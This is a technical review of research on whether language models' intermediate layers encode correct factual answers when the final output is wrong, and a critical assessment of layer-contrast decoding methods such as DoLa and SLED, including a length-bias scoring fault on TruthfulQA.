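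## Wrong answers to factual questions: how often was the right one decodable?

Models get many factual questions wrong even when the prompt contains no obvious source of error, such as false labels or a mistaken opinion. The model may never have retrieved the fact, in which case no layer holds the right answer, or it may have retrieved the fact and then output something else. An intermediate readout can improve on the final output only in the second case.

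### The right answer against eight decoys

Ruscio and Thompson gave 500 questions from PopQA to each of their eight models. The questions cover single facts about people, places and works, such as where a person was born, and many of these facts are obscure. The prompt began with three solved examples so that the models would start their replies with the answer. The models answered only 14% to 28% of the questions correctly.

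Most of the analysis concerns the first token of the answer. A question counts as a failure if, among tokens containing a letter or digit, the right answer's first token doesn't have the highest logit at the last layer. Each model had between 358 and 426 failures.

The researchers then decoded the layers between 40% and 90% of each model's depth. They call a failure readable if, for every decoy,

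best score of the right token at any of these layers > best score of the decoy at any of these layers

The decoys are the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same type, such as other birthplaces. Each decoy is scored at its own best layer, so the search over layers doesn't favor the right token. If the hidden states carried no information about the question, the right token would beat all eight decoys about one time in nine, or 11%.

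The table shows the share of failures that were readable. The tuned reader is the variant of the tuned lens that predicts the last hidden state. Ruscio and Thompson also repeated the experiment on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

| Decoder | Eight main models | Five Qwen3 models |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23%–42% | 27%–33% |
| Tuned reader | 33%–43% | 34%–41% |
| Trained probe | 27%–31% | 25%–28% |
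| Probe trained on random labels | 10%–15% | 12%–14% |
| All three decoders (without the random-label probe) | 10%–16% | not reported |

The random-label probe is trained with a randomly chosen candidate in place of the right answer, and it flags about as many failures as expected by chance. The trained probe flags 14 to 21 percentage points more in every main model, so its result doesn't come from the training procedure alone.

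This control can't rule out a preference for common answers. If "politician" is the right answer to many of the questions about occupations, a decoder that always favours "politician" would beat the decoys on those questions without any information about the person. A probe can learn this preference from true labels but not from random ones. Swapping the right answers between questions of the same type would test for it, but Ruscio and Thompson point out that their control does not do this. The effect may be small, since a model that favours common answers would often output them, and the questions it got right this way would not count as failures.

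The three decoders also differ in which failures they can read. All three recover the right answer in only 10% to 16% of failures. Independent decoders with the same individual rates would all do so in 2% to 5%, so the overlap is larger than chance would produce. For most of the other failures, whether the right answer counts as decodable depends on the decoder.

A readable failure also isn't necessarily a case of overthinking, because the decoys don't have to include the answer the model gave. If Sydney ranked first at every layer but Canberra ranked above Ottawa, Ankara and six other capitals, the failure would still count as readable. These percentages therefore don't measure how often an intermediate layer gave the right answer.

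### Raising the right answer at the last layer

Ruscio and Thompson call the right token's margin over its strongest competitor the selection margin. In a failure it is negative, apart from exact ties. To see what the right token was missing, they edited the final hidden state. The logit of a token is the length of its row in the unembedding multiplied by the state's component in the direction of that row. They call this component the token's support. Writing s for the right token's support, u for the direction of its row and T for the median support that right tokens have when the model answers correctly, the edit is

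h′ = h + (T − s) · u

The competitor's logit changes too, because the two rows usually point in partly similar directions. Suppose "Canberra" has a logit of 11 and "Sydney" 13, both rows have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.5. If T is 16, the edit raises "Canberra" by 5 to 16 and "Sydney" by 2.5 to 15.5, so "Canberra" now has the higher logit. If T is 14, the logits become 14 and 14.5, so "Sydney" still has the higher logit.

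The edit put the right token first in 83% to 92% of failures, whereas moving the state equally far in a random direction did so in at most 0.6%. A different edit, which set the competitor's support to the level that runners-up have when the model is right, recovered only 3% to 8% of failures. So the usual problem is too little support for the right token rather than an unusually strong competitor.

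The edit adds support for whichever token the experimenter chooses, regardless of what the state contains, and would presumably promote a wrong token just as well. The high recovery rate is therefore not evidence that the models had encoded the right answers. The edit worked less often in the smaller Qwen3 models, in 47% of failures at 0.6 billion parameters and 57% at 1.7 billion.

Common tokens also start with an advantage. Ruscio and Thompson averaged the final states over all 500 questions. The average state gave the wrong token a higher logit than the right one in 67% to 82% of failures, and its logits correlated with how often each token occurs in ordinary text (0.50 to 0.57). Selection explains part of this, because the wrong token is by definition the one the model output. Removing the direction associated with frequency recovered the right token in only 2% to 5% of failures, so a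 general bias toward common words explains few of these errors.

### First tokens and full answers

When Ruscio and Thompson applied the edit during generation, the models produced the right first token in 83% to 93% of failures but a fully correct answer in only 31% to 38%. A correct first token may not identify the answer, since a token such as "William" begins many names.

The edit did more than force the model to start with a word. Along with the edit, the researchers blocked punctuation and other non-content tokens at the first step. In the Qwen3 models they also tried the block alone, and the full answer was right in 2% to 5% of failures, compared with 21% to 37% with both.

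Their counts imply that when a model produced the right first token without help, it completed the answer correctly in 76% to 88% of cases. When the edit supplied the token, the model did so in at most 35% to 45%. So in many failures, the model probably didn't have the rest of the answer ready. Testing only for the first token will overstate how often a model had the whole answer at an intermediate layer.

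### Readable failures are not easier to repair

The edit worked slightly less well on readable failures, recovering 74% to 90% of them. If a readable answer were one the model had almost given, the edit should have worked especially well on these failures. Ruscio and Thompson also paired each failure that was readable under the logit lens with an unreadable one that had a similar margin. The edit recovered the readable failures less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 points, although the difference was clearly distinguishable from zero in only five.

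The lower recovery rate for readable failures may follow from the arithmetic of the comparison. Suppose the right token has a logit of 14 and its competitor 16 in a readable failure, while in an unreadable one they have 10 and 12. Both margins are −2. If the edit raises the right token to 15 and hardly changes the competitor, it repairs the second failure but not the first. In the Qwen3 models, readable failures had more support for the right token than unreadable ones with the same margin, and a strong competitor more often kept the edit from working (50% against 20% in the 4-billion-parameter model). The lower recovery rate is therefore compatible with readable failures containing more evidence for the right answer.

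Another experiment removed the right token's direction from the state at the layer where the logit lens read that token most strongly. This lowered the final margin by 1.4 to 3.5, while removing a random direction of the same size hardly changed it. The evidence that the lens detects therefore persists to the output in some form. But the margin could have fallen even if no later layer used that evidence, because each layer adds to the residual stream, and anything removed midway will be missing at the end unless a later layer puts it back.

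### Where failing prompts lose the answer

The models answered some questions correctly in one prompt format and incorrectly in another, where the formats differed in details such as using "Q:" and "A:" or "Question:" and "Answer:". Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 such pairs per model. They copied the state at the last position, three-quarters of the way through the network, from the successful run into the failing one, then let the last quarter of the network run as usual.

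The right token ranked first in 56% to 89% of these runs, compared with at most 12% when the copied state came from a different question. So in most pairs, the late layers could output the right answer when they received a good state, and the failing run's state was already worse before it reached them. This differs from GPT-J with false labels, where removing attention heads in the late layers restored about ten points of accuracy. The copying results don't show whether the failing run ever strongly favoured the right answer and lost it earlier.

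### Confident errors

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, studied wrong answers that models give with near certainty. They asked five base models and their instruction-tuned versions 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They counted an error as confident if the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities was at least 95%. Such errors made up 0.2% to 0.5% of the base models' answers and 2.5% to 9.3% of the tuned models', 10 to 35 times as many.

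They applied the logit lens to up to 500 confident errors per model and recorded the commitment layer, the first layer from which the eventual output stays ranked first. In the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, this was on average layer 28.4 of 32 for errors and 27.3 for correct answers. In Qwen3-8B, it was layer 35.3 of 36 for both. In Mistral-7B, the gap between the top two tokens' logits was at most 0.3 until about 85% of depth, then grew to more than 4 within three layers. Right and wrong answers both emerge late under this lens, so a late change in the readout does not indicate an error.

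Huang and colleagues also report that the right token ranked first in only 3.8% of the tuned Mistral-7B's confident errors, and conclude that these errors are not near misses. They do not say which layer this figure comes from. At the last layer, it would have to be close to zero because the model confidently chose another answer, except when the wrong answer begins with the same token as the right one. The 3.8% therefore doesn't show how often the right token ranked first at an earlier layer.

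The right token ranked much closer to the top on TriviaQA, which asks about better-known facts, than on PopQA. Its median rank in Mistral-7B was 6 on TriviaQA and 42 on PopQA, and in Qwen3-8B it was 5 and 16.

The paper's case studies include a real error like the Canberra example. When asked for the capital of Saskatchewan, Qwen3-8B answered "Saskatoon", the province's largest city. The right answer, "Regina", ranked second among more than 150,000 tokens at layer 16, which is unlikely to be luck, and 14th at the second-to-last layer. The right token fell in rank between these two layers in all eight cases, but it never ranked first at layer 16. The cases are illustrations, so they can't show how common this is. They also contradict the paper's claim that for obscure facts the right token stays outside the top 50 at every layer. In the two cases given as examples of this, it ranked 12th and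 8th at layer 16.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Ruscio and Thompson find the right answer readable in roughly a third of failures, while Huang and colleagues find almost no sign of it. Much of the difference comes from how they measure readability. Ruscio and Thompson count an answer as readable at a layer if it beats eight decoys. Such an answer can still rank hundreds of places below the top of the vocabulary, in which case a model that stopped at that layer would not output it.

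The samples also differ. Ruscio and Thompson include every failure, however uncertain the model was. When a wrong answer has a probability of 95%, the right one can have at most 5%, so selecting confident errors removes most cases where the right answer was a close second. Most of the models Ruscio and Thompson test are base models, which rarely make confident errors.

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) decodes what the MLP blocks add at the last token of the question's subject, such as a person's name, and takes the right answer's best rank at any layer. In a large share of the wrong answers, the right token stayed outside the top 1% of the vocabulary even at its best layer, which means below rank 320 for Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The right answer could still be decodable at other positions or from other components.

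### Facts that the model gets right in other words

A model may get an obscure question wrong because it never learned the fact. To rule this out, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, studied facts that Llama-2-7B-chat got right in one wording and wrong in another. For example, it correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but it continued "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" with "not clear from the provided biographical information".

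For each type of fact, they applied the logit lens and found the layer before the last at which the right token was most often at the top. These are the averages over types of fact:

| Wording | Right token ranked first | Right token in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Model answered correctly | 77.6% | 93.2% |
| Model answered wrongly | 31.3% | 56.7% |

Chance can explain little of the 31%, since a random token would almost never rank first among 32,000. For facts that this model could demonstrably recall, an intermediate layer ranked the right first token highest in nearly a third of the wrong answers. In some of the wrong answers, the right token briefly scored high before later layers suppressed it. Jiang and colleagues conclude that in most of them the model never retrieved the fact.

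Using such a layer in place of the final output would correct at most 31% of the wrong answers and make at least 22% of the right ones wrong. It could therefore increase overall accuracy only if the model's final output was wrong on more than about 42% of the prompts. It would correct a smaller share of the wrong answers when the model doesn't know the facts.

Some of these errors are not false statements. In a sample of about 200, just over half named a wrong entity, and the rest expressed uncertainty or were irrelevant text. When a middle layer favours "mathematics" and the model then writes "not clear", the final output is less informative but contains no false claim about Barrow.

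Jiang and colleagues attribute more of the errors to the MLP blocks than to attention. In failing runs, the MLP blocks lowered the right answer's probability and helped produce the wrong output. Attention heads were the main cause of errors in GPT-J when the prompt contained false examples, but a plain question contains no wrong label for them to copy.

Recall failures also persist in much stronger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have stored 95% to 98% of the facts it tested, but fail to recall 26% to 34% when they answer directly. When they reason before answering, the failure rate falls to 11% or 12%. More computation therefore makes many of these facts accessible, but this does not mean that some layer had already retrieved them during the direct answer.

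### Do wrong answers pass through the right one?

The most direct evidence would be a count of wrong answers for which the model's state first pointed to the right answer and then moved away. *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) has suitable data but does not report this count. Rana asked four instruction-tuned models 2,256 questions whose 62 possible answers were all countries, cities, languages or sports. At each layer, Rana averaged the model's states over all training questions to which it gave the same answer, which produced a centroid for that answer. The readout for a new question is the answer whose centroid is nearest to the model's state.

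In every model, this readout improved abruptly at one layer, between 47% and 71% of the way through. In Llama-3.1-8B, the nearest centroid matched the model's eventual answer on 32% of questions at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15. The state can therefore indicate the eventual answer long before the logit lens output settled on an answer in Huang and colleagues' study, although the models and questions differ.

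Rana then divided the wrong answers into near misses and gaps. A wrong answer is a near miss if the model picks the right option when the same question is multiple choice, in at least three of four orderings of the options. Independent random guesses would meet this threshold 5% of the time. Near misses made up 52% to 60% of the wrong answers in the three larger models and 6% in Llama-3.2-1B.

At the layer of the jump, the right answer's centroid had a median rank of 1 or 2 for near misses, depending on the model, and 4 to 8 for gaps. Where the median was 1, the state was nearest to the right answer's centroid in at least half of the near misses, even though the model then answered wrongly. Some of these may be readout errors, since the nearest centroid at that layer matches the model's final answer for only 67% to 83% of all questions.

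The final output contained much the same information as the layer of the jump. The right answer's rank among the candidates separated near misses from gaps with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82 at that layer and 0.77 to 0.82 in the final output. In near misses, the right answer typically remains a runner-up in the final output.

Rana also built centroids from the true answers instead of the answers given. At 90% of depth, they identified the right answer more often than the models did:

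| Model | Model's own replies | Nearest true-answer centroid |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 73% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48% | 61% |

These gaps of 6 to 13 points are not yet evidence that the earlier layer is more accurate. The centroids are computed from true labels and used to choose among at most 24 answers of the right kind, while the model has to generate an answer without a list of candidates. Only the centroid scores include reworded questions. Ranking the same candidates by their final logits on the same questions would show how much of the gap is due to depth.

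Moving a hidden state from the wrong answer's centroid to the right one's, at 90% of the model's depth, corrected 83% to 97% of wrong answers. Moving it to a third answer's centroid produced that answer almost as reliably, in 82% to 95% of cases. This supports the suspicion, raised about Ruscio and Thompson's edit, that this kind of intervention works whether or not the model had encoded the right answer.

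### Accuracy by layer on factual benchmarks

No published study appears to report the layer-by-layer accuracy of intermediate readouts on TruthfulQA, although claims about truthful middle layers often refer to this benchmark. Da Silva and colleagues came closest, using the logit lens to plot the average probabilities of right and wrong answer tokens. They found that both stay low and then start to rise at the same layer. These averages give no sign of an early stage in which the right answer leads, but they can't show how often each answer led on individual questions.

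*CHAIR* (2025) applied the output head to every layer and trained a classifier on how each answer's score changes with depth. The classifier raised MC1 on TruthfulQA from 0.41 to 0.51 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 0.48 to 0.53 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The scores from all layers together can therefore help choose an answer, at least with labelled examples for training, but this doesn't mean that any single earlier layer is more accurate. The classifier may also have picked up the clues in the wording of TruthfulQA's answers.

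Several studies report probe accuracy by layer instead. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) trained a probe on each attention head to tell right from wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. The best head, in layer 14, reached 83.3%, but it was chosen and scored on the same validation data. Wording alone is enough to reach 69% on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, so 50% is too low a baseline. *DePass* (2025) trained probes on whole hidden states and found that accuracy rose with depth, often exceeding 90% in the middle-to-late layers. These probes judge an answer the experimenter supplies, which is easier than finding the right one.

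Probes that predict whether a model's own answer is wrong often work best before the last layers. In *DRIFT* (2026), the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B on a set of factual questions peaked at 0.877 around layer 20 of 28 and then declined gradually. *HaluNet* (2025) compared thirds of the network, with these average AUROCs:

| Third of the network | Llama3-8B, SQuAD | Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | Llama3-8B, Natural Questions | Qwen3-14B, SQuAD | Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | Qwen3-14B, Natural Questions |
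|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.836 | 0.783 | 0.723 | 0.847 | 0.879 | 0.760 |
| Middle | 0.855 | 0.812 | 0.721 | 0.887 | 0.922 | 0.799 |
| Late | 0.814 | 0.798 | 0.683 | 0.856 | 0.883 | 0.758 |

The middle third of the layers beats the late third in all six comparisons, by 0.014 to 0.041. Errors can thus be slightly easier to detect from a middle layer, but detecting an error doesn't require the right answer. For example, an unfamiliar name in the question may be enough to make a wrong answer likely.

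Huang and colleagues nevertheless cite probes of this kind as evidence that the hidden states do not retain the right answer when the output is wrong. Their probes separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones, which doesn't settle that question either way. The probes also showed no advantage for the middle layers. In the base Mistral-7B, their AUROC rose from 0.74 at layer 8 to 0.81 at layer 31.

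## Decoding methods that contrast layers: DoLa, SLED and their replications

To exploit a right answer at an intermediate layer, a model needs some sign, available without the answer key, that separates right tokens from wrong ones. One possible sign is the way a token's score changes with depth. A decoding rule could use this change to adjust the final output:

new margin = final margin + c × (final margin − earlier margin)

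With c = 0, the rule gives the ordinary output. A positive c moves the output further in the direction the late layers were already moving it, on the assumption that this is towards the right answer. A negative c moves the output back towards the earlier layer, and at c = −1 the output depends only on that layer. If intermediate layers were more truthful than the ordinary output, a negative c should work best.

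The best-known methods push in the positive direction, so their success would not show that the earlier layers are more truthful.

### How DoLa chooses a token

DoLa keeps only the bracketed difference in the formula and drops the final margin. Chuang and colleagues apply it each time the model writes a token:

1. Candidate layers: the experimenter divides the layers into two to four ranges, called buckets, and picks one using validation data. The 32-layer LLaMA-7B has two buckets, layers 0 to 15 and 16 to 31, where layer 0 is the token embedding. Only even-numbered layers are candidates.
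2. Layer choice: DoLa decodes each candidate with the logit lens and selects the layer whose distribution differs most from the final one.
3. Plausibility filter: DoLa discards every token whose final probability is less than α times that of the top token. The usual α is 0.1.
4. Score: each remaining token gets log(final probability / earlier probability). A softmax, the formula that converts logits to probabilities, then turns these scores into a new distribution.

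The measure in the second step is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each distribution with M, the average of the two:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

Suppose a model with a three-token vocabulary has to name the capital of Washington State, and layers 16 and 24 are the candidate layers.

| Token | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Final output | Score against layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
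| Seattle | 79.5% | 65% | 56% | −0.35 |
| Olympia | 20% | 33% | 40% | +0.69 |
| Boise | 0.5% | 2% | 4% | +2.08 |

The divergence from the final output is 0.035 at layer 16 and 0.005 at layer 24, so DoLa selects layer 16. The filter removes "Boise" because its final probability is below the 5.6% minimum. Without the filter, "Boise" would win, because its probability rose eightfold. The softmax gives "Olympia" 74% and "Seattle" 26%, so the method corrects the error.

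If the question had asked for the state's largest city, DoLa would have turned a right answer into a wrong one with the same numbers. DoLa helps only if right answers gain more than wrong ones in the late layers. It also can't change the model's choice when the top token has more than about 91% of the probability, because no other token can then reach a tenth of the top token's probability, and the filter removes any token below that threshold.

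Chuang and colleagues support their assumption with an example in which LLaMA-7B names the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize. The readouts for the name "Wole Soyinka" and the date "1986" kept changing into the last few layers, while those for words such as "was" settled around the middle. Gupta and colleagues found that when a word outside the 1,000 most frequent ranked first at layer 1 of Pythia 6.9B, a different word had almost always replaced it by the last layer. Both results show that later layers change predictions, but not that the changes are usually corrections.

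### Reported gains on the first LLaMA models

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, LLaMA-7B's MC1 score rose from 25.6% to 32.2% and its MC2 score from 40.6% to 63.8%. In the three larger models, MC2 rose by 13 to 22 points, but MC1, which measures how often a model ranks a true answer first, changed by only −1.2 to +0.6 points.

Gains on other tasks were smaller and more even. On FACTOR, where a model picks the true continuation of a passage from four options, accuracy mostly rose by 2 to 4 points in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and by less in the larger ones. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning, it rose by 1 to 4 points. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, it rose by 1 to 3 points in the three larger models and fell slightly in the smallest.

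TruthfulQA also has a version in which the model writes an answer and a second model judges whether the answer is truthful and informative. DoLa usually raises the combined score, but not always the share of truthful answers. The table includes two later tests, from *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) and *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

| Model and test | Truthful, plain → DoLa | Informative, plain → DoLa | Combined, plain → DoLa |
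|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, Chuang and colleagues | 30.4% → 42.1% | 96.3% → 98.3% | 26.9% → 40.8% |
| LLaMA-33B, Chuang and colleagues | 62.5% → 56.4% | 69.0% → 92.4% | 31.7% → 49.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues | 50.8% → 49.2% | 90.1% → 99.3% | 44.0% → 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yu and colleagues | 88.9% → 79.1% | 42.0% → 66.5% | 37.3% → 52.6% |

In the last three rows, the model became more informative and slightly or considerably less truthful. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative. LLaMA-33B gave this reply to 38% of the questions without DoLa and to 8% with it. If all these replies counted as truthful, the truthful share of its other answers rose from about 39% to 53%. DoLa therefore seems to have made LLaMA-33B answer more often, and more truthfully when it did.

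### SLED and the missing discount

Zhang, Juan and colleagues (2024), in *SLED*, compare the last layer with all the earlier layers instead of choosing one. They point out that DoLa does worse when it can choose from more layers, which should not happen if its way of choosing were sound. SLED, short for Self Logits Evolution Decoding, works as follows:

1. Take the k tokens with the highest final logits. For each earlier layer n, subtract their final logits from their logits at that layer.
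2. For each of these tokens i, compute P(n) − e(i), where P(n) is the layer's distribution and e(i) puts all the probability on token i. This is the gradient that training would follow, in reverse, to make layer n predict i.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between this gradient and the difference from the first step. Replace negative values with zero and square the rest.
4. Add up each token's values over all earlier layers and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. The result, m(i), is SLED's estimate of the true distribution.
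5. Adjust the final logits towards this estimate.

With the temperature set to 1, the adjustment is

new z(i) = z(i) − α · (p(i) − m(i))

where p(i) is the final probability and α, here unrelated to DoLa's filter, sets the size of the step. In the Washington example, "Seattle" leads "Olympia" by 0.34 in the final logits. If m is 30% for "Seattle" and 60% for "Olympia", then α = 1 lowers the first logit by 0.26 and raises the second by 0.20. "Olympia" now leads by 0.12.

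A token gets a high m when the later layers changed the logits in much the same way as training on that token would have. SLED therefore also assumes that later layers improve the prediction. Zhang and colleagues checked this on 200 true statements from FACTOR. In Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the last layer predicted the text better than any earlier layer. Some of that difference may come from the logit lens, which fits early layers badly, but the result does not support the idea that a fixed intermediate layer is more truthful on ordinary text.

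SLED raised FACTOR accuracy from 58.2% to 67.3% in Llama 2 7B and from 72.8% to 77.5% in Llama 2 70B. It also improved FACTOR scores in Llama 3, Gemma and Mixtral models. Gains on GSM8K were much smaller, ranging from 0.07 to 0.98 points across six Llama 2 models. In two of the six, the gain was one problem out of 1,319. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) reproduced SLED's Llama 2 results after consulting the original team, so the reported improvements do not depend on one group's code.

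In the Google blog post *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) make a stronger claim about the earlier layers. Their example is a shopper who buys six toys at 10 tokens each, with 10% off for buying four or more. A typical model writes "6 x 10 = 60" and omits the discount. According to the post, many intermediate layers predict "x" instead of "=" after "6 x 10", and SLED uses this to reach "6 x 10 x 0.9 = 54".

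In a similar example in the SLED paper, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, and Llama 2 7B Chat leaves out the factor of 1.2, writing "=" where "x" should come. The figure lists a token for each of several layers, and those for layers 1 to 26 are all the correct "x". These tokens are the estimates SLED makes for each layer in its fourth step, before averaging them, and they depend on the final logits as well as the layer's own. Layer 1 is very unlikely to have worked out the overtime rate, but its estimate can still be "x" if later layers raised the logit of "x" strongly, even though "=" finished ahead. The figure therefore doesn't establish that the layers' own readouts favoured "x", which would make this a case of intermediate layers being right where the output is wrong.

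The post also reports that SLED improves the accuracy of newer models, including Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS, by up to 16% on two datasets. Plain logit-lens readouts for the toy problem would show whether any earlier layer had included the discount.

### A scoring fault that rewards long answers

Experimenters score a reference answer on TruthfulQA by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. A log-probability is never positive, so an additional token can't raise the total. DoLa's score is a log-ratio, which can be positive, and Chuang and colleagues added up these ratios without first applying the softmax.

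Suppose a true answer has 12 tokens with a log-ratio of 0.5 each, and a false one has 6 tokens with a log-ratio of 0.8 each. The totals are 6.0 and 4.8, so the true answer scores higher because it is longer. If the softmax subtracts 2.0 from every token's score, the totals become −18.0 and −7.2, and the false answer scores higher.

Da Silva and colleagues found this fault when they repeated the experiment. With the softmax, DoLa's MC2 score for LLaMA-7B fell from 64% to 52%, still well above the baseline of 41%. Its MC1 score stayed at 32%, compared with 26% for the baseline.

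They also measured how much the fault alone could raise scores. They took the model's ordinary final logits, shifted them so that all were positive, added 20 and summed them without a softmax. This used no earlier layer, yet it raised LLaMA-7B's MC2 from 41% to 62% and its MC1 from 26% to 32%. The right answer in TruthfulQA is often the longest, so rewarding length makes a model look more truthful.

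The same fault probably affects SLED's TruthfulQA results. Zhang and colleagues used the scoring from the DoLa paper, and their baselines for unmodified models are close to the scores that Da Silva and colleagues obtained by adding the length bias on purpose:

| Unmodified model | MC2, correct scoring | MC2, deliberate length bias | MC2, baseline in the SLED paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4% | 61.8% | 59.4% |
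| Llama 3 8B | 48.8% | 64.9% | 63.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.4% | 61.8% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58.2% | 64.8% | 65.7% |

Differences in the prompts could contribute, but they are unlikely to produce such a close match in all four models. SLED scored 0.5 to 3.8 points above these baselines. If both the baseline and SLED scores reward length, the increase doesn't show that true answers became more probable.

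The fault does not affect text that a model generates, because a softmax never changes which token ranks first. The fault therefore can't have caused the improvement in LLaMA-33B's written answers.

### DoLa on ten models

Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa with corrected scoring on ten models from seven families. For each model, they searched four buckets and then six filter settings. The table shows the setting with the best MC1 score on TruthfulQA or the best accuracy on FACTOR's news passages.

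| Model | MC1, plain → DoLa | MC2, plain → DoLa | FACTOR, plain → DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26% → 32% | 41% → 52% | 58% → 63% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% → 29% | 43% → 44% | 72% → 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% → 32% | 49% → 49% | 76% → 76% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% → 26% | 37% → 52% | 51% → 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% → 32% | 48% → 48% | 76% → 76% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% → 37% | 58% → 51% | 69% → 68% |
| OLMo 7B | 25% → 25% | 40% → 40% | 67% → 67% |
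| Llama 2 70B | 37% → 34% | 54% → 54% | 83% → 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% → 35% | 56% → 56% | 85% → 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% → 39% | 63% → 46% | 82% → 82% |

DoLa clearly helped the original LLaMA on both benchmarks. It helped Pythia on TruthfulQA but not on FACTOR. In the other eight models it made little difference or lowered the scores. The largest drop was in Qwen 2 72B, whose MC2 fell from 63% to 46%. Choosing the settings by their test scores favours DoLa, so the lack of improvement is more convincing.

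Even LLaMA-7B's gain depends on the settings. With α = 0.1, the value Chuang and colleagues used, its MC1 score was 25.5%, no better than the baseline. It reached 32% only with the filter switched off. The comparisons for Qwen 2 7B and the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models are less certain because their baselines differ between the main table and the appendix. Qwen 2 72B's large loss appears in both.

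### When the earlier layer has nothing to subtract

Logit-lens plots by Da Silva and colleagues suggest why DoLa often has no effect. In these plots, right and wrong answer tokens start to rise at the same layer. If DoLa subtracts the scores of a layer that comes before this rise and favours neither token, the final order of the two tokens doesn't change.

Yu and colleagues compared DoLa's early readout with the final output in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,000 questions from TriviaQA. They computed the entropy of each distribution, which is highest when all tokens are equally probable. It averaged 1.37 for the final output and 11.75 for the early readout. The early readout was therefore almost uniform, since the highest possible entropy for a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is ln 128,256, or 11.76. The top 25 tokens of the two distributions had, on average, only 0.43 tokens in common.

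They also found that DoLa's layer choice hardly varied. On TruthfulQA, it consistently picked layer 16 from the upper bucket and layer 0 from the lower one, the layers furthest from the output in each bucket. DoLa selects the layer that differs most from the final output, and a layer with almost no information about the answer differs from it a lot.

The original LLaMA may have had more informative early readouts than newer models, but no one has established why. Da Silva and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the second stage of pretraining that many newer models go through. They checked saved versions of OLMo and found that, after 100 billion tokens of training and long before the second stage, answer probabilities already rose only in the late layers.

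A method that relies on the logit lens gets little usable information from that layer, even if the hidden state contains more than the lens can decode.

### Better results from other contrasts

DeLTa, a method tested by He and colleagues, uses the trend differently. It fits a straight line to each token's logit over the later layers, then extends the line to an imaginary layer beyond the last. Unlike DoLa, it keeps the final logits as part of the evidence, but it still assumes that the trend over the late layers favors the correct token.

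The experiment includes a control that applies DoLa's plausibility filter to the ordinary output without comparing layers. For DoLa, the table shows the better result from two buckets, or ranges of candidate layers.

| Dataset and model | Plain output | Filter only | DoLa | DeLTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.1% | 44.1% | 41.9% | 44.1% |
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | 51.3% | 54.5% | 53.3% | 54.1% |
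| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0% | 53.8% | 53.2% | 53.8% |
| StrategyQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 76.9% | 78.1% | 73.8% | 81.2% |
| StrategyQA, Mistral-7B | 65.3% | 69.7% | 71.3% | 72.5% |
| StrategyQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 64.0% | 66.0% | 66.4% | 72.1% |

On TriviaQA, which tests recall of single facts, neither method beat the filter alone. DoLa also did worse than the filter on GSM8K and on a second factual dataset, Natural Questions, with every model and either bucket. The filter never removes the top token, so it can improve accuracy only in random sampling, by excluding unlikely tokens. Researchers who compare DoLa with unfiltered random sampling will attribute this improvement to the contrast between layers.

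DeLTa's gains on StrategyQA are harder to dismiss because it beat the filter by 3 to 6 points. Some of this advantage could still come from less random sampling. If the leading token's logit is rising faster than other tokens' logits, extending the lines widens the gap, as lowering the temperature would. Comparing results with and without DeLTa while always choosing the top token would remove this effect.

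In *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, Das, Jin and colleagues (2024) question whether DoLa should choose an earlier layer by comparing it with the last. They instead choose the earlier layer by the entropy of its own predictions and, like DeLTa, extrapolate past the last layer. They report large improvements over previous methods.

Yu and colleagues' method, PruneCD, keeps the subtraction but replaces the early readout with the output of a pruned model, which skips a few layers, such as 6, 7, 9 and 12, and runs all the others. PruneCD subtracts the pruned model's log-probabilities, multiplied by a constant, from the full model's. It skips the layers whose individual removal most lowers MC1 on TruthfulQA validation questions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the pruned model's predictions had an entropy of 2.27 and shared 15.5 of their top 25 tokens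 with the full model's.

PruneCD raised this model's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.2% to 81.4%, which is about 56 more problems solved. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 54.1%. On TriviaQA, the Llama model gained only 0.5 points. Yu and colleagues got the same GSM8K result with Llama when they used TruthfulQA to choose the number of skipped layers and kept one strength setting for every task, so the result does not depend on tuning for maths.

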